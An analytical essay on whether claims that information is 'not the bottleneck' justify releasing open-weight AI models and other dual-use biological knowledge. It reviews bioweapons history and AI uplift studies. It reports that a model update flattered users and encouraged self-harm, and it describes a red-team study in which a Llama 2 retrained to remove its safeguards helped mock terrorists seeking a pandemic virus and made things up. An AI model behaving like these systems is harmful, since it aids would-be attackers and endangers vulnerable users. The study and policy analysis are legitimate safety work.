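# Does "It Is Not the Bottleneck" Justify Release? Counterfactual Access Arguments about Dual-Use Information and AI

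## The argument and its parts

Dual-use information can be used for good or harm. Examples include the genome of a virus, the details of a software flaw, and the trained parameters of an AI model. When someone objects to publishing such information because attackers would use it, the usual reply is that attackers could get it anyway, or that they could do little with it because they lack something else they need. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) shows that AI researchers took much of this reply from earlier debates in computer security about whether to disclose software flaws.

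An exchange from July 2024 contains most of the dispute. On 9 July, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, asked readers to imagine that scientists had sequenced the genome of an exceptionally deadly virus, and to consider whether they should publish it. Anyone who finds the answer obvious, he wrote, should think twice about publishing the algorithms and parameters of AGI, by which he meant an AI at least as good as a human expert at almost any cognitive task. But he thought publishing the AI systems of the time might plausibly do more good than harm to safety, because it let academics study them and they were apparently not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

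Three days later Judd Rosenblatt (2024) linked the essay, under its own title, on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One commenter pointed out that the US National Institutes of Health does share such sequences, including the genome of the smallpox virus. So people who want to withhold AI models must show either that the institutes are wrong or that some AI information is more dangerous than smallpox. This commenter thought publishing the genomes of dangerous viruses was actively good. Another called it a dangerous mistake, while admitting to being in a minority among scientists. A third had assumed that publication was safe for some simple reason, for instance that an attacker would need a world-class laboratory and perhaps techniques not yet invented. An article from 2002 led this commenter to doubt that, and the commenter then wondered whether the sequence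 had already become irreversibly public.

The smallpox example is good evidence of what a respected institution does but weaker evidence that the practice is safe, because safety depends partly on what laboratories become able to do after publication.

### Two claims and a test

The commenter considered two different kinds of reason. The first, the need for a world-class laboratory, is a bottleneck claim. It holds that attackers lack some other input, so the sequence would not help them much. The second, that the sequence may already have been public, is an availability claim, meaning that attackers can get it, or a good substitute, elsewhere. Availability claims are about counterfactual access, which is what an actor could obtain without the release. Someone can check them by searching libraries and the internet. Checking a bottleneck claim requires knowing what attackers have tried and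 where they got stuck, which is much harder to find out.

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn turns both claims into demands on anyone who would ban open AI models because of bioweapons. Under a "Principle of Substitution", they should have evidence that the models provide information people cannot easily get otherwise. There is no point, for example, in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopedia explains it. Under a "Blocker Principle", they should have evidence that lacking this information actually holds bioweapon-makers back. 1a3orn gives the example of atomic bombs, for which the main obstacle is probably refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

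Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar division. Under "counterfactual possession" they ask whether attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, and under "absorption and application capacity" whether they could understand and use it. They add that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The availability claim is most plausible for strong attackers, such as a state with its own laboratories, and the bottleneck claim for weak ones, who could do nothing with a genome if they had it. Someone who defends a release by considering only strong attackers for the first claim and only weak ones for the second can miss everyone in between.

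Bengio's question suggests an access test: would it be safe to give X to a malicious actor? He asked only about sharing with the public, but the public includes malicious actors. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single release of an AI model reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors at once, and that the developer cannot exclude any of them.

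Someone who would publish X but would not hand it to a terrorist therefore owes an explanation. The availability claim supplies one, that the terrorist already has X. The bottleneck claim is harder to reconcile with the refusal. If the terrorist really can do nothing with X, handing it over should be harmless, so reluctance suggests that the speaker thinks X might help a little, or might help later. However, the test leaves out the vaccine researchers and other honest users whom a publication also reaches, as well as what the terrorist could get without the publication. Failing the test is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether to publish.

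### What release means for an AI model

An AI model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code, which is why Tse and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". A closed model stays on machines its developer controls. Customers send it requests through an interface, and the developer can monitor what they do, refuse requests or close accounts.

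After a model is published, the developer and hosting sites can stop further downloads, but they cannot revoke existing copies, which users can pass on to others (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference this makes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

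People who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards by retraining it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Tse and colleagues point out that an ordinary user does not need to know how, because a more skilled group can do the work once and publish the result. For the release argument, the relevant X is therefore whatever the most capable downloader can get out of the weights, and a claim about what attackers lack has to hold for as long as copies exist, which may be much longer than the developer had in mind.

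### The argument in premises

Let X be the thing that someone proposes to release. In its bottleneck form, the argument runs as follows.

1. An attack of a given kind has several necessary inputs, such as knowledge, skill, material, equipment, money and intent. Without any one of them it cannot succeed.
2. X supplies at most some of these inputs.
3. Would-be attackers are shorter of another input, Y, than they are of anything X supplies.
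4. So X is not the bottleneck.
5. If X is not the bottleneck, releasing X adds no risk, or so little that the benefits outweigh it.
6. If releasing X adds no risk, or so little that the benefits outweigh it, X may be released.
7. So X may be released.

Premise 5 connects "X is not the bottleneck" to "X may be released", and people often leave it out. The LessWrong post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* illustrates how naturally people take this step. Experts test whether an AI model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The model does much worse than a researcher with a PhD, so it probably would not help terrorists much, and the relieved developer can release it as planned.

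Skill and intent are two inputs in premise 1 that are easy to overlook. Skill includes tacit knowledge, such as how to hold a pipette, which people learn by practice and which written instructions do not fully convey. On intent, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Most people with the training seem not to want to carry out an attack, which is reassuring, but we can infer less from this about premise 3, which concerns the few people who do have the intent and who may lack quite different things.

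The shorter, availability form of the argument replaces premises 1 to 5 with the claim that would-be attackers can get X, or something nearly as good, without the release, and concludes that the release adds little risk. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two Brown University students built and published a replica, partly to show that an attacker could easily do the same. But what is easy for two computer science students may not be easy for the attackers in question. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders could have got X elsewhere, in which case the release would benefit them less.

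### What "not the bottleneck" can mean

Whether premise 5 is true depends on what "not the bottleneck" means, and people use the phrase for three different things.

Premise 4 may mean only that X is **not sufficient**, so that nobody could carry out the attack with X alone. This is true of almost everything published. It is also true of refined uranium, since a bomb also requires a working design, yet nobody concludes that governments may hand out uranium. If this is all premise 4 means, premise 5 is false.

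More often it means that X is **not the scarcest input**, since a bottleneck is ordinarily the necessary input whose shortage currently limits an actor most. But the scarcest input for most attackers may not be the scarcest for all of them. In an invented but plausible example, 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that requires only laboratory skill and X. Of these, 990 lack the skill and 600 lack X, so skill is the bottleneck for the group. Six of the ten who have the skill lack X, so four people can carry out the attack before X is published and ten can afterwards. Publication more than doubles the number of capable attackers, even though it is true that X is not the bottleneck for the group.

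*Propaganda or Science* uses the phrase in roughly this sense. It argues that if lack of knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of producing a bioweapon and some other obstacle makes up the remaining 99.9%, an AI model can remove only the 0.1% and so adds only marginally to the danger. That addition is still more than zero, and the essay accepts that a serious discussion must weigh it against the benefits of open models. The example also assumes that a share of the difficulty is the same as a share of the risk, which is true for some ways that inputs can combine but not others.

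In its strongest sense, "not the bottleneck" means that **adding X changes nothing**, so attacks would be exactly as likely and as harmful with the release as without it. Only this meaning implies that a release adds no risk. It is a claim about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds compared with a baseline state of the world. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, compare open models with closed models and with older technologies such as web search. The choice of baseline can decide whether the claim is true. The post *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* says the expected deaths from releasing sufficiently capable models are high "in the current regime", but that much better screening of DNA synthesis orders could reduce the risk and far more advanced biodefence would remove it.

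To measure part of marginal risk, researchers usually measure uplift, the improvement in an actor's performance from using a tool compared with not having it. The result depends a good deal on what the actor has without the tool. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that AI models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with someone who had only the internet. In reply, 1a3orn asks how the result would change if that person also had biology textbooks or subscriptions to academic journals. Uplift is also measured only for the actors tested, while marginal risk depends on how many such actors there are, what they want and how much damage they could do.

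It is very hard to show that adding X changes nothing. The claim has to hold for every attacker, including those nobody has thought to test, and a trial that finds no difference between two groups may have been too small to detect one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is far from showing that the models would provide it. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found the research on several kinds of misuse too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models, so it supports neither the claim that this risk is zero nor the claim that it is large.

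A defender of release can reasonably answer that a small risk is acceptable for a large benefit, and premise 5 allows for this. But the defender must then show how small the risk is and how large the benefit is, and the claim "it is not the bottleneck" establishes neither.

### Where the positions part

Some people would release X because what attackers lack lies elsewhere. Others would withhold it because every necessary input is a barrier, and others again would first measure what the release adds. Five questions divide them:

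- How do necessary inputs combine, and does supplying one of them do anything for an attacker who still lacks another?
- What do attackers in fact lack: information, tacit knowledge, materials, money, or the wish to attack?
- Will they go on lacking it for as long as copies of X are in circulation?
- Can developers judge each release on its own, given the warning from Tse and colleagues that small increases in risk can compound across releases which each look acceptable?
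- Should governments guard other inputs and leave X alone, an approach to which *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* counts open-weight release as the strongest objection, because developers can monitor and revoke access only to closed models?

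## The case for release: what attackers lack is something else

Someone can admit that X would be useful to attackers and still argue for releasing it, if the attackers would get stuck on something else. 1a3orn made this case for open AI models in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). A policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had said that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open-source. 1a3orn followed up its citations on biological weapons, judged them by the Substitution and Blocker Principles, and concluded that none was good evidence for this claim.

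The Blocker Principle is the more durable of the two. As models improve, it gets harder to argue that an encyclopedia or a search engine would do just as well. But even if a model taught bomb physics far better than any textbook, a government could still rely on controlling uranium.

Biology, however, has no obvious equivalent of uranium. Many pathogens occur in nature, and ordinary medical laboratories use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. So people who make this argument mostly say that attackers lack skill and the kind of organisation that can put it to use.

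### What held back past weapons programmes

The main historical work here is by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that intangible factors constrained large state programmes and smaller ones in the same way, including South Africa's and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy added to the problem by limiting how far knowledge could spread within a programme.

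Her 2014 book of the same name describes how little these programmes got for their money. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over sixty years, yet its work on engineered pathogens, the programme's main focus in its final two decades, never got beyond the exploratory phase. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years and ended up with a small arsenal. Aum spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage.

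Ouagrham-Gormley's best example is in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an essay for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it. Starting production took five years, partly because the staff lacked knowledge they gained only when a team from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the protocol to the factory's equipment, expertise and local conditions also required three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. It is hard to think of a fairer test of written instructions, since the recipients were professionals with state backing and the instructions came from the weapon's designers.

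Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the delay to tacit knowledge, which she takes to include much more than unwritten laboratory tips. Individuals have skills they may not know they have, and colleagues can learn these only by working beside them for a long time. A team also has knowledge that no single member fully has, and this tends to disappear when the team splits up. The way an organisation arranges its work also affects what its members can learn from each other.

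Then the programme has to fit the stages together. People who can select or design a pathogen may not know how to produce it in quantity, keep it stable, test it or disperse it. A mistake at one stage can ruin the work done at all the others. Both the American and the Soviet programmes at times had contamination problems they could not solve.

This history makes Ouagrham-Gormley sceptical of predictions that a new technology will bring biological weapons within reach of amateurs. People have made such predictions since the 1980s, about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing technique CRISPR and now AI. They are common enough among bioethicists that *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017) is devoted to explaining why. The earlier predictions have not come true, which is a reason to discount the latest one, though some may have been early rather than wrong.

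Terrorists have done no better than states. Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), West Point's counterterrorism journal, Peter Bergen points out that Aum recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, yet killed 13 people when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Islamic State at one point controlled and taxed more people than live in New York City, but produced only weak mustard gas. Bergen also compares two attacks in the United States. The 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to Bruce Ivins, a leading government researcher on biological weapons, killed five people. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 in an Orlando nightclub with semi-automatic weapons.

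Many would-be attackers may not want a biological weapon. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and they told her that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and cannot vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. AI might make some steps in building a biological weapon easier, but it also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it doesn't yet give anyone much reason to switch to biology.

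### Montague's argument about testing

Much of this history concerns weapons that an attacker has to produce in bulk and deliver. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that an attacker who wants a contagious pathogen faces an even harder problem, although such a pathogen spreads by itself and so might seem to remove the stages where earlier programmes failed. This may be the paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that 1a3orn's essay mentions, since it fits the description and Montague was a research analyst there.

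In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson asked whether the greater danger comes from many people with few resources or from a few powerful actors. They divided an attack into a chain of steps, from the first idea to the final release. According to Montague's reply, they concluded that the many were the greater danger, but noted that this might not hold if one step was much harder than the rest, and Montague thinks there is such a step.

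He argues that an engineered agent can cause a global catastrophe only if it spreads on its own and is new enough that defenders don't already know how to respond. But how an agent spreads depends almost entirely on its environment, including the bodies and behaviour of the people it infects. Nobody can calculate this from the agent's design, however much biology they know and however capable their AI model is, because the necessary data do not exist. Attackers have to test the agent, and test it again each time they change something, since every technology goes through many rounds of designing, building, testing and learning.

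The tests would be slow and expensive, since caged animals are a poor guide to how a disease spreads among people. An attacker who released prototypes to save money could not easily observe the effects without the authorities observing them too. Montague estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and concludes that only deliberate and highly resourced actors could manage it. Restricting access to biotechnology would hardly slow them down, so he would have intelligence agencies look for the testing programme.

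If Montague is right, testing is the main obstacle to biological weapons, roughly as uranium is for nuclear weapons, and publishing information does not remove it. But his model is theoretical, and he offers it because empirical data are missing. He does not derive the figure of tens of thousands to tens of millions. He also infers that the environment accounts for at least 99% of how an agent spreads from how much more complex a host or an ecosystem is than the agent. It isn't clear why relative complexity should measure relative influence. A small change to a virus can matter a great deal, as he says when he argues that every change requires a new test.

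The model also applies only to new agents. Montague treats smallpox as a special case because people already know how it spreads. He argues that doctors also know how to diagnose and prevent it, so governments would probably act quickly and contain an outbreak. That may well be true, but the argument now depends on the strength of the defence rather than on what attackers lack. The exception matters because smallpox was the LessWrong commenter's example of an already public genome.

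### The argument applied to language models

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) applied similar reasoning to AI. It reviewed the published evidence on whether language models could make it easier for an attacker to find information and plan, and whether specialised tools trained on biological data could help an attacker design harmful agents.

Trials comparing language models with the internet alone had found no statistically significant advantage, or, in Anthropic's case, a "minor" one of unclear significance. Peppin and colleagues added that even a real advantage would help only at an early stage. The attacker would still need specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory, materials and a way to disperse the result. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. The biological tools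 still had clear weaknesses at the tasks they were built for, and using them well took considerable expertise. Peppin and colleagues therefore called AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", although they thought it would be irresponsible to dismiss it. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models.

This was a reasonable verdict on the models of the time, the most recent of which was OpenAI's o1, but Peppin and colleagues say it does not extend to future models. It also depended on a model lacking specialised biological capabilities and being unable to help with the other stages. Models have since become better at answering the questions that come up in a laboratory. CTC Sentinel reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in June 2026 that some systems outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures.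 Answering questions about a procedure is not the same as carrying it out, as Ouagrham-Gormley would point out, but it is no longer obvious that models can help only with the first stage.

Peppin and colleagues also found no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages. This suggests that in 2024 nobody knew whether better access helped at those stages, although people sometimes take the lack of studies as reassurance.

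### What the failures prove

Stepnogorsk shows that protocols and samples were not enough. It doesn't follow that they were unimportant, because nobody tried to produce the weapon without them. The same goes for the other programmes. When a group fails at production, we learn that production stopped it, but little about how it would have done without the information it had, or with more.

Citing Ouagrham-Gormley in support of the Blocker Principle raises a more awkward problem. 1a3orn's comparison with uranium suggests that knowledge is a small part of the difficulty and material a large part, but she warns against this comparison in her book. She argues that the great barrier to nuclear weapons is material, while for biological weapons it is expertise. Stepnogorsk finally got going because of knowledge that visiting scientists carried in their heads. Her work is therefore good evidence that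 publishing a protocol gives an attacker less than one might fear. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of an AI model, which can answer follow-up questions and so might supply some of what the protocol leaves out.

Olvera reports two estimates of how many people in the United States could misuse a viral genome, and they support a similar point. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a policy research institute, estimated that of roughly 100,000 people in university biology departments, 20,000 to 30,000 had the necessary laboratory skills and equipment. He assumed that only about a third of those would work out the method from published protocols, which left 6,000 to 10,000. Montague estimated 40 to 70 people, partly because he thought only one person in ten knows how to do a particular late step and only one in a hundred has unsupervised access to a laboratory for long enough.

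Hardly any of these people would want to attack anyone. Still, both experts lower their estimates to account for missing knowledge. If a model could explain the method to everyone Sharkey excludes for not working it out, his estimate would roughly triple. Montague might well deny that a model could teach his late step, but if it could, his estimate would rise to several hundred. Since the two specialists differ by a factor of about a hundred, outsiders should be careful about declaring what the bottleneck is.

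Ouagrham-Gormley's own policy advice also complicates the case for release. She thinks regulation should not be the first response to a new technology, and that it should rest on observing what scientists can do with AI. But she recommends stricter export controls. A covert programme that cannot buy from the usual suppliers ends up with equipment and materials that do not fit together, and has to do extra research to make them work. So she expects export controls to delay a programme, and says they may stop it, even though equipment and materials are not its main obstacle. If that is true of equipment, a defender of release should explain why it is never true of information.

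### Two readings of Aum Shinrikyo

Aum comes up so often because there are so few other cases, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* acknowledges. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction.) Most of what we know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), which drew on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row.

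CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports remarks that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made when the first edition of that study came out in 2011. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person making a chemical weapon can follow the recipe. His remarks support the tacit-knowledge account for biology but weaken it for chemistry. The same cult, with the same leaders and the same need for secrecy, did manage to make sarin. If a recipe is more useful in chemistry, a defender of release cannot assume that the lessons of biological programmes apply to chemical weapons. It would be even riskier to apply them to cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

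Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, explains Aum's biological failure differently. He cites Ouagrham-Gormley's book for the hypothesis that Aum's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A 2023 chatbot would have corrected this misunderstanding. Endo also failed at an important laboratory step although he had the relevant protocols, and Sandbrink thinks he might have succeeded with an AI assistant that could tailor the instructions and help him find out what was going wrong. Sandbrink accepts that Aum also failed for other reasons.

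In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn replies that this is speculation, and that Sandbrink himself leaves open whether language models teach such things better than a search engine does. A textbook might also have corrected Endo's misunderstanding just as well, and Endo, who had a doctorate in virology, could presumably have opened one. But people do not look up what they do not know they are missing, and Sandbrink expects a model to be better than a search engine at pointing it out. That expectation is plausible, though an anecdote about one scientist cannot establish it.

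The protocol that Endo could not follow is the harder case, because both sides can cite it. For Ouagrham-Gormley it would be one more example of instructions failing someone who lacked the skill to carry them out. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she rejects the idea that an AI model can make up for missing skill by troubleshooting. Its advice may contain critical errors that a non-expert would not notice, and even perfect advice does not give anyone laboratory skills. She allows that AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still have to check its suggestions at the bench. Endo was neither an expert in the relevant work nor a complete beginner, and she says least about this middle group.

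Sandbrink and Ouagrham-Gormley disagree about how much tacit knowledge can be put into words. Sandbrink expects AI to do little for bodily skills such as handling a pipette, at least until robots take over the work. But he thinks it could supply undocumented adjustments to a protocol and some of what teams know collectively, because a model can draw on many disciplines at once. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a team's knowledge comes from working together and amounts to more than the sum of what its members know. If she is right, a model would lack that collective knowledge even if it were trained on everything ever written.

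A biologist who replied to 1a3orn's essay on LessWrong gives some support to Sandbrink. When they started in a synthetic biology laboratory, most of their questions were about things like how to check that a step had worked, and seldom about how to hold a pipette. They asked a senior graduate student, and thought a language model could probably answer such questions instead. Another commenter, with a degree in molecular biology, thought most of the barriers were practical and that a would-be attacker would do better to enrol in an undergraduate course.

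### Who has to produce the evidence

Defenders of release can concede much of this and still argue that people who want to restrict publication must prove that it does harm, because restriction has drawbacks too. 1a3orn points out in *Propaganda or Science* that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. If open AI models sped up cures for several forms of cancer, the benefit could outweigh the harm from even a hundred such attacks.

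1a3orn found that much of the evidence on the other side led back to one experiment. Students without scientific training used chatbots to research how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them a good deal of relevant information. No comparison group tried to find the same information with a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots made a difference. 1a3orn suggests that if search engines had been invented in 2020, researchers could have written much the same paper about them, and few people would consider that a good reason to outlaw search. Anthropic's warnings were better evidence, but they rested on data that nobody outside the company could see.

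The biologist who replied had co-authored a second study that also lacked a search-engine group, and conceded that including one would have made it more rigorous. They also conceded that the study did not show that the open models of the day significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism. But they stood by their claim about future models, which they described as "cheap domain experts", and asked whether sceptics would bet on language models having almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. Anyone who expects AI to help cure cancer can hardly take that bet. They also thought anthrax was the wrong comparison, because the agents that worry them could start a pandemic from a single release.

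One commenter who favours open models conceded that AI will help people make weapons, since it helps with most things, but defended release on the grounds that paper and electric light help too and nobody bans them. The commenter wanted evidence that AI helps weapon-makers more than it helps people in general. This position seems easier to defend than the claim that AI is no use to an attacker, but it gives up the bottleneck argument and doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the harms.

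How much evidence one should demand also depends on what is being proposed. 1a3orn had in mind a law that would make it a crime to publish a model, and it is reasonable to want strong evidence before punishing people for sharing information. The policy paper that 1a3orn criticized asked for less. It wanted developers to assess a model's risks and to be willing not to open-source it if the risks outweighed the benefits. As one commenter noted, the paper said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. A developer that keeps its own model closed on incomplete evidence coerces nobody and can still publish the model later, but it cannot take back a model it has published.

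1a3orn suspects that the milder proposals would not stay mild in practice. The second study suggested that anyone who releases a model should carry insurance against catastrophes. 1a3orn answered that if governments had required such insurance for open-source software in 1995, developers would have left 99.9% of it unreleased.

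## The case for withholding: every necessary input is a barrier

People who favour withholding dangerous information can accept all of Ouagrham-Gormley's history and draw the opposite conclusion. Weapons programmes failed because an attack requires many things at once, so anything would-be attackers lack may help protect us, even if it is not the bottleneck. When an attacker lacks both a protocol and the skill to follow it, defenders of release conclude that publishing the protocol would do little harm, but advocates of withholding would rather keep both barriers in place.

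This preference makes most sense if we don't know which obstacle is stopping people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. With so little evidence, anyone who removes one obstacle because they expect another to be enough takes an irreversible risk on everyone's behalf. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

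Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, recommends a "Swiss cheese model" of defence, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. He was talking about deliberate measures, but people who favour withholding see attackers' ignorance as another layer, one that already exists and that publication would remove for everyone.

The access test is a way of noticing that layer. A scientist who thinks about publishing something for "the public" probably pictures colleagues and students. Asking whether it would be safe to give the same thing to a terrorist reminds the scientist that publication also reaches people they would rather not think about.

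### Amodei on motive and ability

This reasoning supports being careful about everything, so it gives little guidance about what to withhold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that some steps in producing biological weapons need knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that this was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks" (The Washington Times, 2023).

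*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes six months of research with biosecurity experts, which found that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He argued that safeguards at responsible companies would not be enough, because bad actors could steal a model, build their own or adapt a powerful open one.

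In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and suggests that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people rarely turn to violence, though Bruce Ivins seems to have done so with the anthrax letters. A powerful AI model would give a disturbed loner a virologist's ability without the years of training that now keep most violent people from making a biological weapon.

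Suppose, for example, that in a population of ten million, 1,000 people have the motive for a mass attack and 10,000 have the ability. If motive and ability are unrelated, one person on average will have both. If motive is ten times rarer among people with the ability, there will be on average one such person in every ten populations of this size. Now suppose that an AI model gives everyone the ability. Under either assumption, 1,000 people then have both. So a stronger negative correlation makes us safer today, but it also means that the model would increase the risk by more. The example exaggerates, since no model can give everyone a laboratory, but it shows why Amodei isn't reassured by how rarely biologists attack anyone.

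It is hard to tell whether the correlation exists. Thousands of biologists behave well, which fits it, but they would also behave well if hardly anyone, educated or not, wanted to cause a plague. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against it. Amodei replies that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed must be capable, whatever the correlation among everyone else. He is right, but this also means successful attacks cannot confirm his view. His argument doesn't need the correlation, because even if motive and ability are unrelated, the number of dangerous people in the example rises from one to 1,000.

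Amodei thinks the best objection is that people may not use the ability once they have it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, and it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent men. It might also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience even with a model guiding them. He calls this "very flimsy protection". He points out that forms of violence go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change. Ideological terrorists can also be patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. He thinks an attack is unlikely the moment one becomes widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up over millions of people and several years.

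The point about patience seems to deserve more weight. Long training teaches skills and also selects for discipline, and a model that supplies the skills does not supply the discipline. The loner may also be the wrong person to worry about. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were still more concerned about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist who gets help from an AI model already has the discipline and possibly the laboratory. Amodei mentions experts only briefly, but they may be the better reason to withhold a capable model.

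The period Amodei gave the Senate ended in July 2026. Six months earlier, he wrote that, by Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a non-biology science or engineering degree through the whole process. This assessment falls just short of his prediction. It also comes from a company that sells access to closed models and could gain from restrictions on open ones. A tripled likelihood is also hard to interpret without the starting figure, since three chances in a million are still very few.

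### Esvelt on people who already have the skill

In *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) biologist Kevin Esvelt says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch without further training. But he says nobody knows of a virus that would cause a new pandemic if released. He argues that if researchers identified one and told the world, they would give all 30,000 people access to something as lethal as a nuclear weapon.

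The usual bottleneck claim is false for these 30,000 people. They have the laboratory skill but do not know which virus to make.

Esvelt's argument also makes Montague's less reassuring. Montague thinks that by far the hardest part of an attack with a new pathogen is testing whether it spreads among people. If so, an attacker's best hope is that somebody else will do the testing and publish the result. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, including Esvelt (2023), note in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* that some research agencies, hoping to develop better defences, support efforts to find or create potential pandemic viruses and share their genomes. Montague would presumably doubt that laboratory work can establish how a virus will spread among people, but if it can't, the work is also much less useful for choosing which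 vaccines to develop.

The figure of 30,000 is uncertain. In the interview it is "at least" 30,000, while Gopal and colleagues write "as many as" 30,000 and cite an earlier paper by Esvelt. Montague's estimate for the United States, as Olvera reports it, was 40 to 70 people. The logic of Esvelt's argument holds with any of these numbers, but the size of the danger depends on which one is used. If one skilled person in 100,000 would use such a virus, we should expect 0.3 attackers among 30,000 people and 0.0005 among 50.

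Esvelt's side does not reject every bottleneck claim. Gopal and colleagues accept that smallpox could cause a new pandemic, but say it is largely out of reach for non-state actors because it is so complex to assemble. They seem comfortable relying on that claim about what attackers lack, but they object to publishing the last thing that a large group of capable people is missing.

### The SecureBio study of 2023

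Gopal and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or MIT, wanted to know what would happen if a developer published the weights of a future model with excellent safeguards. No such model existed in 2023, so they simulated one. They had people ask Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model, for help while making their malicious intentions obvious. Even a model with mediocre safeguards refuses such requests, so they thought Llama 2 would behave much like a future model with near-perfect safeguards. They also used a version that other developers had retrained to stop refusing.

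The 17 participants came from the Boston area and ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none specialised in virology. They played terrorists who wanted the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. Gopal and colleagues chose this virus because most people now have some immunity, so it would be unlikely to spread. The participants put their questions to both versions and could also search the web.

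The original model almost always refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information in one to three hours, although one came very close. Several learned that the plan would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. The altered model also made things up, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

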